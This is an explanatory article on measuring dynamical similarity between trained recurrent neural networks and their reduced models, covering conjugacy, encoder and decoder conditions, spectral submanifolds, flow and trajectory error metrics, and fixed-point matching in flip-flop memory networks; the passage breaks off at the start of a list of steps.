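# Measuring dynamical similarity between a recurrent network and its reduced model

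## What it means for a small model to have the same dynamics as a large network

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their activity back into one another, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity the moment before. Researchers in theoretical neuroscience train such networks, often with a hundred units or more, on memory and decision tasks, and then try to work out how the trained network, here called the original network, solves its task. They often answer with a much smaller reduced model, one or two equations meant to capture how the activity of all the units changes over time. Measuring dynamical similarity means checking to what extent the network and the model change over time by the same rule. The result depends on what counts as the same rule and on how one translates a state of the network into a state of the model.

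### A recurrent network as a dynamical system

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, use a common form of network. The activations of its N units form a vector x, which changes at the rate

x' = −x + W tanh(x) + B u(t).

W is the N × N matrix of connection weights between the units, u(t) is the input, and B contains the input weights. The function tanh maps each activation into the range from −1 to 1, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the resulting values.

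Each possible activity pattern is a point in an N-dimensional state space. While the input is constant, the right-hand side of the equation assigns a direction and a speed to each point. These directions and speeds make up the flow field, f, and a trajectory is the path that follows it from a starting state. Changing the input changes the flow field, so comparing two systems requires holding the input fixed or matching it in both. It is often easier to work in discrete time with the step map F, which takes each state to the state one time step later.

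A fixed point is a state p with f(p) = 0. The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of f, describes how small disturbances around p evolve. For the network above, it is −I + W diag(1 − tanh²(p)), where I is the identity matrix. A disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes as e^(λt). If the real part of λ is negative, the disturbance shrinks with time constant 1/|Re λ|. A nonzero imaginary part adds rotation. A fixed point is stable if every small disturbance shrinks, and a saddle if some shrink while others grow.

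Many analyses also count slow points, states where the speed is tiny but not zero. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that the cut-off for "slow" is subjective, and that the Jacobian's linear approximation holds near fixed points but not near slow points.

Some important structures are larger than a point. A limit cycle is an isolated closed trajectory, which the system repeats with a fixed period. An invariant manifold is a curve or surface that trajectories never leave once they are on it. If the manifold also attracts nearby trajectories, they soon move almost as if they were on it, so the motion along it is a natural reduced model. Marraffa and colleagues used this to replace a 100-unit decision network under constant input with a polynomial equation in one variable.

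### Where reduced models come from

Besides fitting equations to motion on an invariant manifold, one can reduce a network by projection, which is older and simpler. A matrix M turns the N activations into a few weighted sums, and one rewrites the dynamics in terms of those sums. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), the weights of the reduced system appear as MWM⁺, where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M, a generalization of the inverse to non-square matrices. One can also approximate the trained network by a network with a low-rank weight matrix, whose recurrent input can point in only a few directions, or train a small network to imitate the large one, which is called distillation. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) cites examples of both low-rank approximation and distillation, including a trained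 network reduced to a circuit of two variables.

None of these procedures guarantees that the reduced model keeps the network's dynamics. A projection can discard a variable that matters later, a fitted equation is constrained only by the trajectories in its training data, and a distilled network may have learned only the outputs. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), which studies networks of piecewise-linear units, points out that searching through ever smaller models conflates finding the minimal dynamical structure with successfully training a model that has it. A two-variable model may therefore fit badly because training failed, even if the network has two-variable dynamics.

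### Why matching outputs or activity shapes is not enough

Qian and Pehlevan built networks that solve the same task in different ways. In one task, a network receives two noisy input streams and a cue, and must output the running total of the cued stream. They trained 40 networks in the ordinary way, and all of them learned the same solution. For each cue, the network has a line of nearly fixed points, and its state moves along this line as the total changes. They then trained more networks with an added penalty that was larger when the new network's activity could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity better. These networks also learned the task, but they used oscillations. Their fixed points were unstable, and they no longer represented the running total along a line of slow states.

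The difference affected performance outside the training conditions. One of the oscillating networks did moderately better than the ordinary ones when the input was very noisy, though the ordinary networks usually did better under conditions like those in training. A reduced model with one slow variable per cue could approximate the outputs of either kind of network fairly well, but it would misdescribe the dynamics of the oscillating kind.

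On some other tasks, networks develop different solutions without a special penalty. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical training settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) found the same for networks that switch between rhythms, where the solution depended on the random starting weights. Knowing the task and the output is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism.

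Two systems can produce the same activity while following different rules. Suppose a state moves around a circle of radius 1, and let r be its distance from the centre and θ its angle. The rules r' = r(1 − r²) and r' = 0, each with θ' = 1, produce exactly the same motion from any start on the circle. Under the first rule, the circle is a limit cycle, and a state pushed out to r = 1.1 falls back to it. Under the second, the state keeps circling at 1.1. Recordings of the undisturbed motion cannot distinguish the two rules, however precise they are. Conversely, the same mechanism can produce trajectories of different shapes, because stretching the coordinates changes the shape of every trajectory without changing the mechanism. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) make the general point in *Beyond DSA* that geometric measures compare the shapes of trajectories, while the question is about the rules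 that generate them.

### Five senses of "the same dynamics"

The table lists relations between two systems, with flow fields f and g and step maps F and G, from strictest to loosest. In it, ∂φ(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of φ at x, and h∘F means "apply F, then h".

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal flow fields | f(x) = g(x) at every state |
| Smooth conjugacy | A smooth relabelling of states φ, with a smooth inverse, satisfies ∂φ(x) f(x) = g(φ(x)) |
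| Topological conjugacy | A continuous relabelling h, with a continuous inverse, satisfies h∘F = G∘h |
| Orbital equivalence | A continuous relabelling, with a continuous inverse, carries trajectories onto trajectories in the same direction, at any speed |
| Same fixed points | The fixed points pair off one to one, with the same stability |

Two networks trained separately have no reason to share coordinates, so it rarely makes sense to require their flow fields to be equal. Conjugacies drop this requirement. They instead require a map h between the two state spaces that satisfies h∘F = G∘h, where F and G are the update maps of the two networks. This means that stepping the first network and then relabelling its state with h gives the same result as relabelling the state and then stepping the second network. In continuous time, this must hold for steps of every length. Godara and colleagues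 take this as the precise form of "same computation".

A smooth conjugacy preserves the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at every fixed point, and so the time constants there, but a topological conjugacy can change them. For example, the systems x' = −x and y' = −3y have time constants of 1 and 1/3, yet the change of variables y = x³ turns the first into the second, because y' = 3x²x' = −3x³ = −3y. This map is continuous in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth because it has infinite slope at zero.

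*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for linear systems x' = Ax. A smooth conjugacy between systems with matrices A₁ and A₂ exists only if A₂ = HA₁H⁻¹ for some invertible matrix H. If no eigenvalue has a zero real part, trajectories can be matched continuously as long as the two matrices have the same number of eigenvalues with positive real parts and the same number with negative real parts. By that standard, a damped oscillation and a plain decay are the same. A reduced model meant to explain how long a network's memory lasts therefore needs to be smoothly conjugate to the network.

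Both kinds of conjugacy preserve the period of a limit cycle. Orbital equivalence does not, so an oscillator with a period of one second is equivalent to an otherwise identical one with a period of two. Kuznetsov (2023) notes this loss of timing information in *Topological Equivalence, Bifurcations, and Structural Stability of Dynamical Systems*. Chen and colleagues use a smooth form of orbital equivalence, ∂φ(x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)) with c(x) > 0, which does not fit neatly into the table's order. Because speed does not matter under this relation, x' = −x and y' = −3y are equivalent without any relabelling, but a damped oscillation and a plain decay are still distinct.

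Matching fixed points is the easiest test to carry out, but also the easiest for systems with different dynamics to pass. Compare r' = −4r, θ' = 1 with r' = −r(1 − r²)(4 − r²), θ' = 1. Both have a single fixed point, at the centre, with the same Jacobian. Every trajectory of the first system converges to the centre, but in the second, any trajectory that starts beyond r = 1 converges to a limit cycle at r = 2 and keeps oscillating. Testing for a conjugacy would reveal this difference. *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings* (2021) states that a conjugacy pairs periodic orbits one to one and preserves their stability.

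### Encoders, decoders and the loss of dimensions

Every relabelling in the table is invertible, and no such relabelling maps between spaces of different dimension. If a smooth relabelling φ took the state of a hundred-unit network to a single variable, ∂φ(x) would have to be invertible, but a matrix with one row and a hundred columns has no inverse. A one-variable model therefore can't be conjugate to the whole network. It can only have the same dynamics as some part or summary of it.

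Two maps make this precise. An encoder E takes each state of the network to a state of the reduced model, and a decoder D takes each reduced state back to a full activity pattern. Szalai (2022), in *Data-driven reduced order models using invariant foliations, manifolds and autoencoders*, counts a reduced model with step map G as genuine if it satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- E(F(x)) = G(E(x)) for every network state x in the region of interest: encoding and then stepping gives the same result as stepping and then encoding.
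- F(D(z)) = D(G(z)) for every reduced state z: the network, started from a decoded state, moves to the decoded version of the next reduced state.

Szalai shows that if either condition holds for a single step, it holds along whole trajectories. Under the encoder condition, network states with the same encoded value continue to share an encoded value as they evolve, so the model correctly predicts the encoded quantity from every starting state, but only that quantity. Under the decoder condition, the surface of decoded states is an invariant manifold, and the model predicts the activity of every unit, but only for states on that surface. Restricted to this surface, the network has as many dimensions as the model, and the relations in the table apply again.

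A popular way to find E and D is to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each recorded state and reconstructs it, so that D(E(x)) is close to x. Szalai argues that good reconstruction shows where the data lie but need not reveal an invariant structure. The existence of a step map G for the reduced model is not evidence of such a structure either. We can define G for any encoder and decoder by decoding a state, running the network for one step and encoding the result, even if the chosen variables have nothing to do with the network's dynamics.

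### A worked example in two variables

Let the "network" have just two variables, with a coupling strength b between them:

x' = −0.1x + by
y' = −5y

The proposed reduced model is z' = −0.1z. The Jacobian has eigenvalues −0.1 and −5 for every value of b, so y decays fifty times faster than the slow part of x, and dropping y seems harmless.

The model is exact with the decoder D(z) = (z, 0), because the line y = 0 is invariant and the equation for x on that line is the same as the equation for z. A test that started the network only from states on this line would therefore show no error.

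Off the line, the obvious encoder is z = x. It satisfies the encoder condition only if −0.1x + by equals −0.1x, which fails whenever b and y are both nonzero. Solving the equations from a start at (x₀, y₀) shows how much this matters:

x(t) = (x₀ + by₀/4.9) e^(−0.1t) − (by₀/4.9) e^(−5t).

The second term soon vanishes, leaving the slow decay that the model predicts, but starting from x₀ + by₀/4.9 instead of x₀. With b = 4.9, x₀ = 0 and y₀ = 1, the encoder gives z = 0, so the model predicts that x stays at 0. In fact x climbs to about 0.90 by time 0.8 and then decays slowly; at time 10 it is still 0.37. If x₀ is 2 instead, the model follows 2e^(−0.1t) while the network settles onto 3e^(−0.1t), and the prediction stays a third too low.

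Now keep the reduced equation and the decoder and change only the encoder, to z = x + by/4.9. Then

z' = −0.1x + by − 5by/4.9 = −0.1(x + by/4.9) = −0.1z,

and the model is exact for every starting state. With b = 4.9 this encoder gives the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) the same value, and they do share the same long-run future. Both encoders agree on the line y = 0, and both undo the decoder. So the reduced equation is neither right nor wrong on its own; what one tests is the equation together with its encoder.

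A reduced model can also be exact without being useful. The encoder z = y with the model z' = −5z satisfies the encoder condition exactly, but it describes only the part of the system that decays almost immediately.

*Data-Driven Nonlinear Model Reduction to Spectral Submanifolds via Oblique Projection* (Bettini, Kaszás and colleagues, 2025) analyses this system with general decay rates α and β and coupling δ. The shift is then δ/(β − α) times the starting value of the fast variable. It appears because the slow and fast directions are not at right angles, and strong coupling can make it large even if the two rates are far apart.

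In nonlinear systems the wrong encoder can do worse than shift the starting point. Otto, Macchio and Rowley (2023), in *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders*, give the example x₁' = 0.1x₁(1 − x₁²), x₂' = 10(x₁² − x₂). It has stable fixed points at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), a saddle at (0, 0), and a fast vertical fall onto a curve very close to x₂ = x₁². Suppose the decoder has learned a slightly wrong curve, x₂ = 0.95x₁² + 0.05. On it the flow has a strong vertical component, pulling back towards the true curve. Projecting the flow onto the learned curve at right angles mixes that pull into the slow motion and gives

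x₁' = −0.85x₁(1 − x₁²)/(1 + 3.61x₁²).

The sign of the model's dynamics is flipped, so it has a stable state at 0 and unstable states at 1 and −1, the reverse of the true system. Projecting vertically instead recovers x₁' = 0.1x₁(1 − x₁²). Between the two true stable states, the learned curve is never more than about 0.05 from the true one, so a small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the model has the right dynamics.

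Later work describes the correct encoder in general terms. Near an attracting manifold, the states that converge fastest onto the same trajectory form a fiber, which meets the manifold at a base point. *Taming High-Dimensional Dynamics* (2025) proves that sending each state to the base point of its fiber minimises the long-run prediction error. Fibers are hard to measure in general. Bettini and colleagues cite a two-variable system whose fibers took 500 trajectories to reconstruct, and they instead use a linear approximation that they can fit from a single decaying trajectory. Part of the difficulty is that laboratory experimenters cannot choose starting states freely. A researcher with a trained network can start it in any state, and so can check an encoder directly by pushing the network off the decoded surface, encoding the new state, and seeing whether the model and network still agree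 after the fast transient has died away.

### False matches and false mismatches

A comparison can produce a false match, where two systems score as alike although their mechanisms differ, or a false mismatch, where they score as different although their mechanisms are the same. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues argued that purely geometric measures make both errors, which they call false positives and false negatives. They proposed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which compares linear operators fitted to each system's activity.

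Comparing the cue-following networks by their outputs would produce a false match, as would comparing the two circular motions by their undisturbed trajectories. The encoder z = x produces a false mismatch, because the reduced equation has the right slow mechanism and the error comes from the encoder. Whether some results count as errors depends on the chosen relation between the network and the model. For example, a metric that scores a damped oscillation and a plain decay as alike is correct if the claim is topological conjugacy, but produces a false match if the claim is that the model reproduces the network's time scales and rhythms.

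## Comparing flow fields directly: a decision network and an oscillator reduced to polynomial equations

A reduced model is easiest to check when it describes motion on a surface inside the network's own state space. Each state of the model then corresponds to a known state of the network, so one can compare the two velocities there without searching for a change of coordinates. Marraffa and colleagues built two such models in 2025, both for 100-unit networks. One is a single polynomial equation for a network that makes context-dependent decisions, and the other is a pair of polynomial equations for a network that produces sine waves. For each network, they located a fixed point, found the invariant surface through it that carries the slow motion, and fitted polynomials to the surface and to the flow along it.

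### Spectral submanifolds

Close to a fixed point, a network behaves almost like the linear system x' = Ax, where x is the displacement from the fixed point and A is the Jacobian there. The eigenvectors of A span lines and planes that are invariant under the linear system, meaning that trajectories starting in them stay in them. Any combination of these is a spectral subspace. A natural reduced model keeps the subspace whose eigenvalues have the largest real parts, because it contains the slowest-decaying motion and any growing motion. The full nonlinear system has curved invariant surfaces tangent to this subspace at the fixed point, though the flat subspace itself is generally not invariant.

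There are usually infinitely many such surfaces. In the system x' = −x, y' = −2.5y, trajectories follow curves of the form y = C|x|^2.5, all tangent to the x-axis at the origin. Only the axis, with C = 0, has a finite third derivative there. A spectral submanifold (SSM) is the smoothest invariant surface tangent to the chosen subspace, which in this example is the axis. If the second rate were −2, the curves would be parabolas, all equally smooth, so smoothness would not determine a unique surface. The theory therefore excludes resonances, where a whole-number combination of the eigenvalues inside the subspace equals an eigenvalue outside it (here, 2 × −1 = −2).

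A spectral submanifold (SSM) extends beyond the region where the linear approximation holds, and it can contain several fixed points or a limit cycle. Cenedese, Axås and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Prediction of Non-Linearizable Dynamics via Spectral Submanifolds*, point out that no continuous, invertible change of coordinates can make a system with two isolated fixed points linear. A reduced model of a network with two possible decisions therefore needs nonlinear terms.

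To find the surface, let η be the coordinates along the chosen subspace and y the remaining ones, and write the network as η' = p(η, y), y' = q(η, y). A surface y = h(η) is invariant if

q(η, h(η)) = ∂h(η) p(η, h(η)).

The left side is the velocity the network gives y, and the right side is the velocity y must have for the state to stay on the surface. This equation is the continuous-time form of the decoder condition from the previous section. The reduced model is then η' = p(η, h(η)).

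For the two-variable system of Otto and colleagues, x₁' = 0.1x₁(1 − x₁²), x₂' = 10(x₁² − x₂), substituting h = ax₁² + bx₁⁴ + … into the equation gives 10 − 10a = 0.2a from the x₁² terms and −10b = 0.4b − 0.2a from the x₁⁴ terms, so a ≈ 0.980 and b ≈ 0.019. At x₁ = 1 these two terms add up to 0.999, very close to the value x₂ = 1 at the stable fixed point (1, 1), even though the expansion is around the saddle at the origin.

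### How SSMLearn fits the surface and the flow

Marraffa and colleagues did not solve the invariance equation term by term for their networks. They simulated trajectories and gave them to SSMLearn, an algorithm that Cenedese and colleagues had introduced for mechanical and fluid systems. With y now standing for the whole network state, measured from the fixed point, the algorithm works in two steps:

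1. It sets η = Vᵀy, where the columns of V span the spectral subspace, and fits the surface y ≈ Vη + Hφ(η). Here φ(η) lists all products of the reduced variables from degree two up to a chosen order. The algorithm picks the coefficients H that minimise the squared distance between the training states and the surface. If V is already known, this is a convex problem, so it has no false minima.
2. It fits a polynomial η' = Wᵣφ(η), now with linear terms as well, to the motion of the training trajectories in the reduced coordinates.

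A fifth-order flow in one variable has only five coefficients, while a sixth-order flow in two variables has 27 for each equation.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Delayed Dynamical Systems via Spectral Submanifolds* (2026) stresses that this regression does not recover the Taylor expansion of the surface. In the example above, the single quadratic term that fits best near the origin is 0.980x₁², but the one that fits best on average over [−1, 1] is about 0.994x₁². Regression can be the better choice far from the fixed point. When Cenedese and colleagues predicted how a simulated beam responds to strong shaking, the fitted model agreed with direct simulation at amplitudes where a seventh-order Taylor expansion did not. However, the fit depends on which states the training trajectories visited.

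The encoder is the projection Vᵀy, and the previous section showed that such projections can be wrong for states off the surface. In the decision-network test that Marraffa and colleagues plot, the reduced trajectory starts only after the fast transients have died away. A good result in such a test supports the model on the surface but doesn't show that the encoder is accurate for states off it.

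### Two errors, for the surface and for the trajectories

Marraffa and colleagues report two numbers for each model. The manifold fitting error (MFE) is the mean distance between the observed states and their projections onto the surface. With encoder E, decoder D and P observed states yⱼ, it is

MFE = (1/P) Σ ‖yⱼ − D(E(yⱼ))‖.

The normalised mean trajectory error (NMTE) compares each observed state with ŷⱼ, the decoded state that the reduced model predicts for the same time after starting from the same initial condition. Cenedese and colleagues define it as

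NMTE = (1/P) Σ ‖yⱼ − ŷⱼ‖ / ‖y_ref‖,

where y_ref is a reference state, such as the data point farthest from the origin.

| Network | Reduced model | MFE | NMTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision network, sensory input on | one variable | about 0.007 | about 0.03 |
| Decision network, sensory input off | one variable | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Sine-wave network | two variables | about 0.02 | about 0.5 |

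The MFE depends only on the surface, so a model with the right surface but the wrong flow would have the same MFE as a correct model. *Data-Driven Modeling and Forecasting of Chaotic Dynamics on Inertial Manifolds* (2023) uses a normalised version called "invariance error", which also measures only how far the data lie from the surface, not whether a trajectory that starts on the surface stays there. With a trained network, one can test this directly by evaluating both sides of the invariance equation.

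### The decision network

The decision network receives two sensory inputs, s₁ and s₂, and a context cue that marks one of them as relevant. Its output should take the sign of the relevant input. When s₂ is relevant and equals 0.15, the network has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable fixed point with a single unstable direction. The SSM is the curve that runs from the unstable point in both directions to the two stable ones. Marraffa and colleagues fitted a fifth-order polynomial to the flow along this curve, and its zeros match the fixed points they found in the full network.

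A simpler polynomial shows how such a system can decide:

η' = (1 − η²)(η − c), with −1 < c < 1.

The states η = 1 and η = −1 are stable, and η = c is unstable. A trajectory that starts at 0 moves to 1 if c is negative and to −1 if c is positive. Similarly, the relevant input to the network barely moves the two choice states but shifts the unstable point between them along the curve, so that the usual starting states fall on the correct side of it.

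Under this explanation, the input need not push the state towards the correct choice. At s₂ = 0.036, the projection of the input vector onto the curve points towards the wrong choice, yet the network still reaches the right one. A reduced model that added a push in the correct direction could reproduce the network's choices but would have the wrong mechanism. Comparing its flow with the network's at each input value would reveal the difference.

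The reduction also changes how to interpret the network's "line attractor". Mante and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2013, had described a line of slow points that attracts the state while the sensory inputs are off. Marraffa and colleagues find a stable fixed point in this region and identify the line as that point's slowest SSM. States quickly approach this curve, then move along it towards the fixed point slowly enough to look stationary for a while, although only the fixed point is actually stationary.

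This input-off model is local. The network's two choice states still exist when the inputs are off, but trajectories that start near the origin do not enter their domains of attraction. The one-variable model describes convergence to a single stable state, which is correct for the states Marraffa and colleagues sampled but incomplete for the whole network. If a candidate reduction has fewer fixed points than the original network, one should first check whether the missing ones lie outside the region the model is meant to cover.

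The one-variable decision model can also predict the wrong choice for some initial states, even though its trajectory error is small. The model separates the two choices at a single point, whereas the boundary in the 100-unit network is a 99-dimensional surface that the SSM crosses at the unstable fixed point. An encoder that projects orthogonally onto the unstable direction will put some states on the wrong side unless the boundary is perpendicular to that direction. To check for this, one can start the network from states on both sides of the boundary, well away from the SSM, and count how often the model predicts the wrong choice.

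### The oscillator

The sine-wave network receives a constant input that sets the frequency of its output. Marraffa and colleagues found an unstable fixed point with one pair of complex eigenvalues whose real part is positive, so nearby states spiral away from it. They fitted the corresponding two-dimensional SSM to third order and the flow to sixth order. The resulting model has a limit cycle that attracts the trajectories. For a target frequency of 1.9 Hz, the model oscillates at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz.

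The mechanism and the frequency are therefore nearly right, yet the NMTE is about 0.5, more than ten times that of the decision model with its input on. A small difference in frequency can produce an error of this size. If two oscillators have the same amplitude and start together but differ in frequency by 0.01 Hz, they are 0.01t cycles apart after t seconds. At 50 seconds they are half a cycle apart, on opposite sides of the limit cycle, and at 100 seconds they coincide again.

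If the limit cycle is a circle of radius 1, the distance between the two states after t seconds is 2|sin(0.01πt)|. Averaged over a test of length T, for T up to 100 seconds, this gives

2(1 − cos(0.01πT)) / (0.01πT).

The result is about 0.03 for a one-second test, 0.16 for five seconds, 0.5 for 16 seconds and 1.27 for 50 seconds. The same pair of oscillators can therefore have a very low or very high trajectory error, depending only on the length of the test.

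We cannot tell whether this explains the 0.5, because Marraffa and colleagues do not name a cause or give the length of the test trajectories. Their frequencies are also rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02 Hz. Another possibility is that the model spirals outwards at a slightly different rate and reaches the limit cycle out of phase. On a circular cycle, a constant delay of 0.08 of a cycle (about 42 milliseconds) would give an error of 0.5 even if the frequencies were identical. An error in the cycle's size or shape could also contribute.

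The late arrival has a precedent in Cenedese and colleagues' model of periodic vortex shedding behind a cylinder. Their third-order model had the correct unstable fixed point and stable limit cycle but an NMTE of 117%, which they attributed mainly to a phase mismatch on the way to the limit cycle. For comparison, two states at random phases on a circle are on average 127% of the radius apart. Raising the order of the flow to eleven reduced the error to 3.86%.

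Gradual drift also occurs in practice. *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes* (2026) examines neural-network models of a similar periodic flow, with amplitudes correct to within 0.15%, and finds that the long-run error is accumulated phase. If the network follows sin(ωt) and the model follows sin(ωt + φ), their difference is

2 sin(φ/2) cos(ωt + φ/2).

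A pure phase error oscillates at the same frequency as the signal and grows with φ, so it can look like a failure to capture the oscillation.

One can separate errors of timing from errors of shape by allowing the model's clock to run slightly faster or slower. *A geometric method for model reduction of biochemical networks* (2015) defines the trajectory error as

min over a of ‖x(t) − x_red(at)‖ / ‖x(t)‖,

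with a close to 1, because its reductions slightly change the period of an oscillation. Adding a free time shift would also absorb a late arrival on the cycle. If the error then falls to a few per cent, the model has the right cycle, and one can report the frequency ratio and the delay as separate results. A frequency ratio other than 1 still rules out an exact conjugacy, but here the discrepancy is only about half a per cent.

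Marraffa and colleagues also fitted a single model to cover a range of inputs. Its limit-cycle frequencies match the network's to within about 0.1. If that figure is in hertz, the model and the network could be half a cycle apart after five seconds. That accuracy is enough to explain how the input controls the frequency, but not to predict the state at a particular moment.

### Scoring the flow instead of the trajectory

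Comparing velocities avoids the accumulation of phase errors, because each comparison starts afresh from the same state. Let fᵢ be the network's velocity at sampled state i and gᵢ the model's velocity there, in the same coordinates. Two general scores are

normalised squared error = Σ‖fᵢ − gᵢ‖² / Σ‖fᵢ‖²

mean cosine = (1/P) Σ (fᵢ · gᵢ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖gᵢ‖).

The squared error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a model that predicts no motion, and fast states dominate it. The cosine gives every state equal weight and ignores speed, so a model that runs at twice the correct speed everywhere still has a mean cosine of 1. The cosine is undefined at fixed points, where the velocity has no direction. For the oscillator, a half-per-cent error in speed may matter, so one needs the squared error or a direct comparison of periods.

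The velocities also have to be in the same space. One option is to decode the model's velocity and compare ∂D(z)g(z) with f(D(z)) in the network's state space. This can produce a false mismatch. Take the system of Otto and colleagues again, with the correct equation z' = 0.1z(1 − z²) and the decoder D(z) = (z, z²). Between the fixed points, this parabola is never more than about 0.005 from the true invariant curve. On the parabola, the network's velocity is

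(0.1z(1 − z²), 0),

but the decoded velocity of the model is

(0.1z(1 − z²), 0.2z²(1 − z²)).

For states spread evenly over −1 < z < 1, the normalised squared error is 1.33, worse than predicting no motion, and the mean cosine is 0.72. This happens because the fast decay rate of 10 multiplies the small distance from the true curve. A distance of 0.005 becomes a velocity error of 0.05, which is larger than the slow motion's maximum speed of about 0.038.

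The alternative is to encode the network's velocity and compare ∂E(x)f(x) with g(E(x)). With E(x) = x₁, the error in this example is zero. This comparison is reliable only if the encoder is good, and a bad encoder can even reverse the stability of this system's fixed points, as in the previous section. If the decoded score is poor but the encoded score is good, one should check how far the surface is from being invariant before rejecting the reduced equation. If two systems don't share coordinates, one has to learn an alignment before computing the cosine.

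### The choice of sampled states

Both scores are averages, so they depend on which states are sampled. *Probabilistic Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for Robust Discovery of Latent Neural Dynamics* (2024) computes the mean squared error of the velocity along trajectories, after a linear alignment. *Meta-Dynamical State Space Models for Integrative Neural Data Analysis* (2024) plots flow fields at random points on a two-dimensional grid, which can include states that no trajectory visited. Sampling along trajectories gives more weight to the states that the task uses and over-represents regions where the network moves slowly. Grid sampling can reveal missing attractors but may also penalise a model for errors in regions that the network never enters.

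Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained 100-unit networks on the same two tasks and looked for the directions in the weight matrix whose removal most changes the network's next step. On the decision task, keeping 15 directions found at states along the average trajectories was enough to hold performance close to the original. The network performed much worse with the same number of directions found from random states. However, average trajectories can pass through regions that no single trial visits.

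In the same work, a local difference in flow changed a network's decision. Krause and colleagues approximated the network's weight matrix by keeping only its largest singular components. With 60 components, the approximation followed the original trajectories closely to both choices. With 61, it reached the same endpoint for both choices, even though 61 components approximate the weights more accurately. The two versions' recurrent flows differed substantially only in the region that the activity crosses at the start of a trial. An average over the whole state space could easily hide this difference, so it's worth scoring the flow separately for the start of the trial, the approach to each choice and the neighbourhood of each fixed point.

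### A false match near a bifurcation

A one-variable example shows the danger precisely. Suppose the network is x' = μx − x³ with μ = +0.01, and the reduced model is the same equation with μ = −0.01. The network has stable fixed points at 0.1 and −0.1 and an unstable one at 0. The model has only one fixed point, a stable one at 0. The network can therefore store one bit indefinitely in the sign of x, while every state of the model decays to zero.

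The two velocities differ by 0.02x. Over states spread evenly on [−1, 1], the mean square of this difference is 0.000133, and that of the network's velocity is 0.1389. The square root of their ratio is 0.031, a relative root-mean-square difference of about 3%. The next table repeats the calculation for narrower ranges. In one dimension, the cosine between the velocities is 1 where their signs match and −1 where they differ, which here is 0 < |x| < 0.1.

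| Range of sampled states | Relative root-mean-square difference | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3% | 0.8 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 13% | 0.6 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 114% | 0 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 418% | −1 |

Both systems are the same in every row. On the widest range, the large velocities near x = 1 and x = −1 dominate the squared error. The cosine is more sensitive because it does not depend on speed, but 0.8 could still be mistaken for a good score in a high-dimensional comparison.

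The difference is clear only in long trajectories. Starting from x = 1, the network is at 0.230 and the model at 0.207 after 10 time units, but after 300 units the network is at 0.100 and the model at 0.005. The model may therefore describe the network adequately for a task that lasts 10 units. But if the claim is that the network holds a memory in a stable state, the 3% score wrongly indicates a match.

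Trained networks can come close to such changes. Marraffa and colleagues find four saddle-node bifurcations, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point appear or vanish together, as the relevant input to the decision network passes through zero. All four occur for inputs between −0.015 and 0.020, a range that includes the weakest training inputs, ±0.009. The fixed point that anchors the SSM disappears as the input changes, so SSMLearn cannot produce one input-dependent model for the whole range, although Marraffa and colleagues prove that an attracting one-dimensional slow manifold persists throughout. A reduced model with a slightly misplaced bifurcation would have the wrong number of fixed points for some of these inputs, even if its average flow error were small. For weak inputs, one therefore has to solve for the zeros of both flows at each input value and compare their number and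 stability.

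## Matching fixed points: flip-flop memory networks and piecewise-linear reductions

One can count and classify the fixed points of two systems without knowing how their coordinates correspond. This makes fixed points a convenient basis for comparing a network with a separately built reduced model. Memory networks are the standard example, because a network that holds patterns indefinitely often stores each one as a stable fixed point.

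### The three-bit flip-flop

The flip-flop task has three input channels and three outputs. Each channel occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1 and is otherwise silent. The corresponding output must take the sign of the latest pulse on its channel and hold it until the next one, whatever happens on the other channels. The network must therefore store one of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs.

A natural reduced model has one variable for each bit:

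xᵢ' = xᵢ − xᵢ³ + pulses on channel i, for i = 1, 2, 3.

Between pulses, each variable has stable fixed points at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0. Together, the three variables have 27 fixed points, one for each combination of −1, 0 and 1. The eight stable ones lie at the corners of a cube. The midpoint of each edge is a saddle with one unstable direction, which leads to the corners at both ends.

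Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a 1,000-unit network on this task and found 26 fixed points.

| Unstable directions | Three-variable model | 1,000-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 (corners) | 8 |
| 1 | 12 (edges) | 16 |
| 2 | 6 (faces) | none found |
| 3 | 1 (centre) | none found |
| 4 | impossible | 2 |

The reduced model matches the network's stored memories but not its unstable fixed points. The network has more than one saddle between some pairs of memories, and no three-variable model can reproduce a point with four unstable directions.

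Which fixed points a reduced model needs depends on what it is meant to explain. Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for the two points with four unstable directions, but they showed that the network uses a saddle to flip a bit. For the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), they raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The trajectories passed closer and closer to the saddle until the network switched to the new memory. A reduced model of bit-flipping therefore needs this saddle, but could probably omit the other two points.

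### Searching for fixed points

Running a network forward finds its stable fixed points but usually misses its saddles. Sussillo and Barak instead minimise

q(x) = ½‖f(x)‖²,

which is zero only at fixed points. For a network with step map F, the equivalent is ½‖F(x) − x‖². The full matching procedure has five steps:

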